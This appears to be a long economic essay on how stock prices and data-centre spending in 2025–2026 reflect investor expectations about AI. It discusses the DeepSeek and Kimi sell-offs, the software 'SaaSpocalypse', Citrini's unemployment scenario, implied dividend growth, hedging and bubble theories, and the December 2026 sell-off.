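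The belief that R1 would reduce demand for AI chips was probably wrong. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for chips doesn't fall as long as people ask for at least ten times as many answers. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1's release.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that prices reflect all available information. DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million figure in December 2024 and released R1 a week before the sell-off. Investors may have needed that time to check the claims, or they may have sold because DeepSeek was suddenly getting so much attention. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, and Taboga does not try to separate the effect of those reports from that of the DeepSeek news.

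Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also close to the best models, but it cost about half as much to use as OpenAI's rather than a small fraction, so investors had little reason to expect lower demand for chips. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses, fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also make AI models but have many other products, fell little. These movements are consistent with investors believing that one more strong competitor had arrived, although renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares also affected prices that week.

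### Software firms and AI agents

Software shares fell so sharply in the first week of February 2026 that Bloomberg called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or renting out programs by subscription. The news reports cited in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) linked the fall to fears about AI. Coding agents had become good enough that customers might build their own programs instead of renting them, and a customer that replaced some of its staff with AI would need fewer subscriptions.

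Fears about the distant future can lower a share price sharply while current sales hold up. Suppose a software firm earns $1 a share every year and investors discount future profits at 8%. The share is worth $12.50, of which about $4 comes from the next five years' profits. If investors decide there is a 30% chance that AI will wipe out all profits after that, the price drops by about a fifth.

Figures on software spending and employment do not yet show the decline that investors feared. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the share of US software investment in programs that firms built themselves fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share in packaged software rose. Software publishers employed 653,000 people in August 2026, close to their 2022 peak of 664,000. But statisticians value software that firms build themselves by what they pay their developers, so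 the investment figures would miss the extra output if a team used AI agents to build twice as much at the same pay. The investment figures also end before software share prices fell.

Later in February, investors sold shares in companies that maintain old software. Anthropic had been promoting its Claude models as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 firms over the three trading days centred on 24 February. Shares in eight firms that sell such maintenance or related services, including IBM and Accenture, fell 6.4% relative to those of seven large software and cloud companies.

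That result fits investors believing that AI would take over the maintenance work. But sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms also lost 2.6% on the same measure, even though they pay for modernisation and should benefit if it becomes cheaper. Something else was probably lowering financial shares, and investors were also reacting to a work of fiction about AI during those three days.

### Citrini's scenario of mass unemployment

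On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario written as a memo from June 2028, in which US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026). Share prices dropped the next day. DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason, though Citrini and Shah had said that it was not a prediction. The investing blog Kelvin Learns Investing (2026) listed ServiceNow, Salesforce, DoorDash, Visa and Mastercard among the shares that fell. Because ServiceNow and Salesforce were also in the COBOL study's comparison group, the maintenance firms' total losses were probably larger than 6.4%.

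The scenario describes a loop, which the newsletter Frontera sets out step by step. AI improves, so companies cut office staff. The laid-off workers stop spending, which reduces companies' sales and profits. The companies then buy more AI to cut costs, and more people lose their jobs. AI makes the economy more productive, but too few people can afford what it produces.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a reply. The standard economic objection to such a loop is that the lost wages go to other people. A firm that replaces a worker who cost $100,000 still has that money. It can keep it as profit, pay it to an AI supplier or cut its prices, and in each case somebody else has more to spend. Total spending falls only if those people spend less of the money than the worker did and nobody borrows what they save.

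Suppose the worker would have spent $95,000, but the shareholders who receive the money instead spend only $40,000, or $55,000 less. If companies borrow that $55,000 to build data centres, total spending stays the same. If they don't, interest rates tend to fall until other people borrow more, and the central bank can speed this up. US interest rates in 2026 left plenty of room for cuts, and Congress could also give money directly to households.

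Between 1780 and 1840, British workers fell behind without a collapse in demand. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% over that period, while real wages rose by only 12%. Factory owners invested much of the difference. This is weaker evidence that demand would hold up if the change takes two years instead of sixty, because a deep recession could begin before the central bank or Congress responded. Even if total spending holds up, most of it could come from the owners of AI, which would be no comfort to people who lose their jobs.

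The fall in share prices is consistent with investors thinking the scenario slightly more likely. If the S&P 500 would fall by 38% in such a crisis, a rise of five percentage points in the probability of the crisis should lower the index by about 2% today. But the memo contained no new evidence about what AI could do, and some investors may have sold only because they expected others to. Tariff threats were also in the news, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the memo as only part of the cause.

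### When the winners are not yet listed

Shares in established companies can fall because investors expect a new technology to succeed. The economists Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic made this argument in 1999 to explain the US stock market's fall in the 1970s and its later rise. The total value of listed companies fell from more than 100% of GDP in 1972 to 45% by 1974. The ratio stayed low for about a decade but was above 200% by the late 1990s.

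Greenwood and Jovanovic proposed that investors in the early 1970s already understood that computers would transform business and that the large companies of the day would be slow to use them. The share prices of the expected losers could fall at once, but investors could not yet buy many of the eventual winners because those companies did not exist. Microsoft, for example, began in 1975 and first sold shares to the public in 1986.

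Suppose the listed firms in an industry earn all of its profits, $10 billion a year. A new technology will double the industry's profits to $20 billion, but new firms will earn three-quarters of that. The listed firms will then earn $5 billion, so their shares should lose about half of their value, ignoring the delay before profits change. An index that contains only those firms would fall even as investors became more optimistic about the industry.

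The oil shock of 1973 and high inflation could instead explain the crash. In a later paper, Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic found that share prices had fallen most in the industries that went on to invest most in computers, which supports the technology explanation. Still, few investors had ever used a computer at the time, so it is hard to believe that they foresaw so much so early.

The release of Kimi K3 fits the pattern. Zhipu AI lost a third of its value, while Moonshot, which had made the better model, was not yet listed. Within days, Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion. The share prices of listed Chinese AI laboratories therefore showed the losses but not Moonshot's gain. The falls in software and maintenance shares may likewise show only the losses, if the profits move to AI developers or to firms that don't exist yet.

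The pattern fits the rest of the market less well. After ChatGPT's release, the established firms most exposed to AI gained value, especially those with their own data. Large listed companies also hold stakes in the main newcomers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Amazon in both, so shareholders can own part of the newcomers before they go public, which investors had few ways to do in the 1970s.

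### Attention to AI without belief in AGI

These price movements show that investors are trying to work out who will profit from AI, but not that they expect AGI. An investor could believe that chatbots save office workers a little time, that training will get cheaper and that coding agents will replace some subscriptions, and still think there is no chance of AGI this century. Citrini's scenario comes closest to AGI, but it assumes only software that can do most office jobs. Even a small rise in the probability investors assign to that scenario could move prices noticeably.

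Comparisons between firms are also poorly suited to detecting a belief in AGI, because they remove changes in the overall level of share prices, where any effect of AGI on the whole market would appear. If investors came to think that AGI would double every company's profits, all shares would rise together and the gap between the most and least exposed firms would stay at zero. If they expected robots to follow soon after, McDonald's might gain as much from replacing its staff as IBM, and the gap could even shrink.

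## How much future AI growth do share prices assume?

A general belief in AGI is more likely to show in the overall level of share prices than in the gaps between firms, and that level is high. On 1 October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 41 times its companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, according to *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from CEIBS, a Shanghai business school. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) of the European Central Bank noted in *The AI boom* that this ratio, called the CAPE, was already close to its historical peak by August. Investors may be paying this much because they expect AI to raise profits enormously, but there are other possible reasons.

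### From a share price to a growth forecast

If a share's dividend grows at a steady rate forever, the present values of all the payments add up to

price = next year's dividend / (discount rate − growth rate).

At a discount rate of 7%, a share is worth 20 times next year's dividend if the dividend grows by 2% a year, 25 times if it grows by 3%, and 50 times if it grows by 5%. But if growth rises from 2% to 3% and the discount rate rises from 7% to 8%, the share is still worth 20 times next year's dividend.

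Under the Ramsey rule, expecting a faster-growing economy raises the discount rate by an amount that depends on *θ*, people's dislike of uneven spending over time. The table assumes that dividends grow as fast as the economy, that impatience is 1% a year, and that investors demand an extra 4% for the risk of holding shares.

| Growth of the economy and of dividends | Price / dividend if *θ* = 0.5 | If *θ* = 1 | If *θ* = 2 |
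|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

So news of a coming boom could raise the market by 60%, leave it unchanged or lower it by 30%. If *θ* is 1, shares could trade at an ordinary multiple of dividends even if every investor were certain of AGI.

The discount rate depends on growth in the whole economy, but the growth rate in the formula is that of one share's dividends. If investors expect a company to take a growing fraction of the economy's income, its shares can be worth far more even when *θ* is 1. A high price is therefore better evidence that investors expect some firms' profits to outgrow the economy than that they expect the economy itself to grow quickly.

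In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use the formula to infer expected dividend growth from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They added a 5-point risk premium to the thirty-year real yield of 2.7%, rounded the result to a discount rate of 8%, and concluded that investors expected dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation.

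Nobody can observe the risk premium directly. Dividends are only part of what shareholders receive, because many companies also buy back their own shares. Changing the assumed risk premium or the assumed payout to shareholders changes the answer a lot, as these unrounded figures show.

| Premium for risk | Implied growth if dividends are the only payout | Implied growth if buybacks are as large as dividends |
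|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 points | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 1 point | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The same price fits investors who expect a long boom in profits and investors who expect ordinary growth but hardly mind risk.

A later part of the same paper gives further reason to doubt the 7% figure. Wachter and Wachter calculate how the possibility of AI booms would affect discount rates, assuming the equivalent of *θ* = 1. Once AI dominates the economy, the safe interest rate is about half a percentage point higher than without AI, and the premium on shares is about 3 points higher. An asset that paid out everything the economy consumes would trade at 49.5 times its annual payment with or without AI booms. If that model is right, expected growth can't be inferred from the market's overall multiple.

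### What data-centre spending implies

Capital expenditure is another sign of expectations, because managers who build too much lose money. Wachter and Wachter's main estimate starts from capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
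| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The companies spend some of this money abroad, so the comparison with GDP is rough. Telecommunications investment in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion the five firms spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out. The firms must then have owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. That is enough to replace worn-out equipment and expand their stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times its earlier size. In the model, firms want equipment in proportion to their productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold.

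The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so this increase adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get much larger figures by assuming a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
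| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario is based on the spending figures. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and the companies' budgets don't show how likely or how large any later jump would be. But even 5% is about eight times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity over ten years.

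That estimate describes what managers believe, and they may be wrong, just as companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The five firms may also be competing for a market that only one or two of them can win. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming that each firm expects to be the sole survivor. Each firm's own spending then implies a rise in productivity, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

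This test doesn't rule out that the five firms are spending to take customers from one another. If Amazon expected to take over all of the other four firms' 2022 business, it would need 2.4 times its own 2022 equipment, even with no rise in productivity. That is more than the 2.0 times that its spending implies, and the same is true of each of the other firms. The firms probably don't all expect to win all of the others' business, but the hope of winning some of it could explain much of their spending.

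The profits needed to justify the spending are large but not extraordinary. Between 2022 and 2027, the firms would add about $1,050 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return, so each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year to cover that return and depreciation. The additional equipment would therefore have to earn $420 billion a year after running costs, or about 1.3% of US GDP.

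For comparison, the 2.1% of work hours that AI already saves Americans is worth roughly $400 billion a year at their wages. Customers keep much of that benefit, so the firms need people to use AI considerably more, or need to earn the money abroad or from advertising. They don't need AGI, let alone growth of 30% a year.

### Why prices can be high without high expected growth

An accountant who fears that AI will take her job might buy shares in AI companies, because the shares would rise just when she needed the money. She might pay more for them than their average payout justifies, as people do for fire insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates how much this motive could add to prices. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve.

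In the model, AI has a small chance each year of suddenly raising total consumption by 50% but halving the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level and other companies' to 1.2 times. If the annual chance of this event is 0.1%, AI shares trade at 10.4 times dividends and other shares at 9.8. If it is 1%, the ratios are 26.5 and 13.3.

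AI shares would cost more than other shares even if nobody wanted them as insurance, because their dividends are likely to grow faster. But if the event left the household's spending unchanged, the same equations would give ratios of about 11.8 and 9.7. Most of the gap at a 1% chance therefore comes from insurance.

This motive probably doesn't explain much of today's prices. The people who most need insurance against losing their jobs own few shares. People who buy insurance also accept a low average return, but the shares most exposed to AI in the study by Borri and colleagues did unusually well. A run of good news could have hidden a low average return, but two years of strong returns are not evidence of one.

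Uncertainty about growth can also raise share prices. Suppose investors discount a share's dividends at 7% and think they will grow by either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds. The share is worth about 17 times its dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, so investors will pay the average, about 33 times. If they were sure of 3% growth, they would pay only 25 times. When they find out which growth rate is right, the price will rise or fall by half, even though they made no mistake in setting it.

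Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in 2009 how uncertainty of this kind can produce a boom and then a bust even when a technology succeeds. At first only a few companies use it, and investors can offset the risk that it fails by owning many other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, a failure would hurt nearly every company at once, so investors demand a higher return. If good news raises expected growth from 3% to 4% but the added risk raises the return investors demand from 7% to 9%, the share price falls from 25 times dividends to 20.

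A third explanation is that a boom creates some of the wealth that investors hoped for. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of AI equipment. At the high level, the equipment's rich owners save so much that interest rates stay low enough to make the equipment worth maintaining.

If investors had accurate expectations, the economy would never move from the first state to the second. When investors overestimate returns, they temporarily push up share prices, and companies build more. If this lasts long enough, the economy may have enough equipment to stay in the second state after prices fall. If prices fall too soon, the economy returns to the first.

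How long the optimism lasts matters as much as how strong it is. In the model, investors who start out overestimating annual returns by 4 percentage points but learn quickly could be overestimating them by only 1 point after six years, while investors who start with an error of 2 points but learn slowly could still be off by 1.25. The slower learners might finish the build-out despite starting out less optimistic.

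In the January abstract of his paper, Caballero called such booms "rational but fragile", so investors who paid high prices could have been right. He changed this in the June version, where the transition happens only if those investors are wrong.

Caballero's model is an illustration that he did not fit to data. AI equipment also wears out faster than the equipment built in earlier booms. American railway companies expanded their network from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and abandoned most of it only decades later. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, less than a third of that value is left after four years. Buildings and power connections last longer, but after a crash the economy would have only a few years to find a use for the chips.

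People who call the AI boom a bubble usually mean that share prices exceed the value of the payments shareholders will receive. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review tests for bubbles, from asset-pricing theory to statistical methods. Any such test needs a benchmark for the right price. An analyst who left out the value that insurance or uncertainty adds to shares would set the benchmark too low and could find a bubble where there was none.

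### Why prices can be low despite high expectations

Competition may pass most of AI's benefits to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948 as profit above an ordinary return on investment. Buyers received nearly all of the rest through lower prices.

Suppose investors expect AI to create $5 trillion of value a year, about 16% of US GDP. If developers keep 2.2% of that as extra profit, they earn $110 billion a year, which is worth $2.2 trillion at 20 times profits. If they keep 20%, their profits are worth $20 trillion. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over many innovations, and the few companies that can afford to train the best AI models might keep more, but cheap rivals such as DeepSeek make that harder. Without knowing what percentage investors expect developers to keep, we can't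 infer from the value of AI companies how much value investors expect AI to create.

Some of the gains may also go to companies whose shares the public cannot buy. OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a possible listing in 2027, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). Until it lists, indexes of public shares include its value only through the stakes that listed companies hold.

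The documents AI companies file to list their shares are a poor guide to what investors expect. SpaceX, a rocket company that plans to put AI data centres in orbit, applied for a listing in May and estimated its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion. Wachter and Wachter point out that $22.7 trillion of that figure was another organisation's estimate of the entire digital economy.

Governments could take much of the profit as well. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without AGI and $1,000 billion with it, and investors put the chance of AGI at 20%. If we ignore discounting and risk, the company should be worth $280 billion today. If investors also expect the government to tax away 80% of the extra value, they will pay only $136 billion. An observer who did not account for the expected tax would conclude from that price that investors saw a 4% chance of AGI.

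Chen's model suggests that a government would have good reason to impose such a tax. In one example, AI multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the typical household's. A 30% tax on the consumption of AI's owners would raise that household to 3.5 times its original consumption, even with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted. People who expected this help would have less need for AI shares as insurance, so the prospect of the tax would lower their price in a second way.

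Extreme outcomes are harder to price. A share is worthless if AI kills everyone or a government seizes the company without compensation. Investors who thought either outcome was likely would therefore pay less for AI shares, even if they expected AI to become very powerful.

### The market in early December 2026

The S&P 500 was expensive by the CAPE, but Nvidia was not expensive relative to its expected profits. In mid-October, Nvidia's shares cost about 18 times the earnings analysts forecast for the coming year. The CAPE exaggerates the difference because it compares current prices with average earnings over the past ten years, including years before the AI boom.

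Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's fourth-quarter target. Customers had responded coolly to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Ghosts in the Machine adds that competition from Anthropic contributed to the shortfall. Sales that OpenAI loses to Anthropic hurt OpenAI's investors, but they do not reduce total demand for AI or for the chips that run it.

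Technology shares fell sharply on Friday 4 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the missed target.

| | Change on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5%, to 7,297 |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | more than −3.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.06 points, to 5.02% |

Shares in Oracle, which had set up a $50 billion financing programme in February to pay for data centres, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

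News about Nvidia also contributed to the fall. The news site Semafor reported that the company would probably file its quarterly accounts late, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), puts Nvidia's trouble ahead of OpenAI's. But Nvidia's shares were already down 4% before US trading opened, and South Korea's main share index had fallen by 5.2% on the news about OpenAI.

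New figures also showed that the US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, and bond yields fell. Lower yields usually help shares, and most companies outside technology held up better, so investors had probably lowered their forecasts of AI profits in particular.

Investors need not have lowered their expectations for AI by much. At a discount rate of 8%, a one-year delay to all of a company's future profits reduces its value by about 7%, close to Nvidia's fall that day. An investor could have sold Nvidia because OpenAI's customers were a year behind schedule, while still expecting as much from AI in the long run.

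Andersson and colleagues had warned in August that share prices were likely to fall whether or not investors were rational. Railways, electricity, radio and the internet all transformed the economy, and in each case share prices soared and then crashed. Investors were either rationally uncertain, as in Pástor and Veronesi's theory, or overconfident.

Shares can be likely to fall without being overpriced. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI shares will lose 30% of their value and a 30% chance that they will double. A fall is more than twice as likely as a rise, yet the average outcome is a gain of 9%. Andersson and colleagues also accept that people can identify these patterns only in hindsight, and that prices could rise much further before they fall. Their warning is therefore more useful for judging how much loss a pension fund could survive than for deciding when to sell.

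The losses would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Euro area households hold about €440 billion in US technology shares, mostly through funds that track large indices. If enough of them withdrew their money during a crash, the funds would have to sell shares, which would push prices down further. Andersson and colleagues think policymakers now have much less room to cut interest rates or increase public spending than they did after the dot-com crash.

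### Large profits or explosive growth?

Investors and managers clearly expect AI to earn large profits. The five big technology companies could not otherwise justify their spending plans, and some are borrowing to fund them. They may be spending partly to beat one another, but that makes sense only if the eventual winner will have a very profitable business.

Nvidia's share price suggests investors do not expect its profits to grow quickly for long. Suppose Nvidia paid out all of its earnings and investors discounted them at 10%. If they expected profits to grow by 30% a year for five years and 3% a year after that, they would pay nearly 40 times next year's earnings. The shares trade at 18 times next year's earnings, so investors seem to expect profits to level off much sooner, perhaps because customers will design their own chips or spend less on data centres. Neither would prevent AGI,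 so Nvidia's price is weak evidence about AGI.

Share prices can be justified without explosive growth. The 7% annual dividend growth that Wachter and Wachter infer is far below 30%, and it falls to between 2% and 5% under other reasonable assumptions about risk and buybacks. But share prices don't rule out explosive growth either. If *θ* is about 1, investors who became sure of it would demand a higher return, which would cancel its effect on the market as a whole. They would also demand a higher return on bonds, and real yields in late 2026 are consistent with some chance of explosive growth but not with confidence in it.

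The S&P 500's high price may have little to do with AI. If investors now accept an extra return of only one percentage point for the risk of owning shares, ordinary growth is enough to justify what they pay. That would explain the index's price, but not why companies plan to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres in a single year. The simplest explanation for both the price and the spending is that investors expect AI to be a very large business, one that ordinary economic growth could support.
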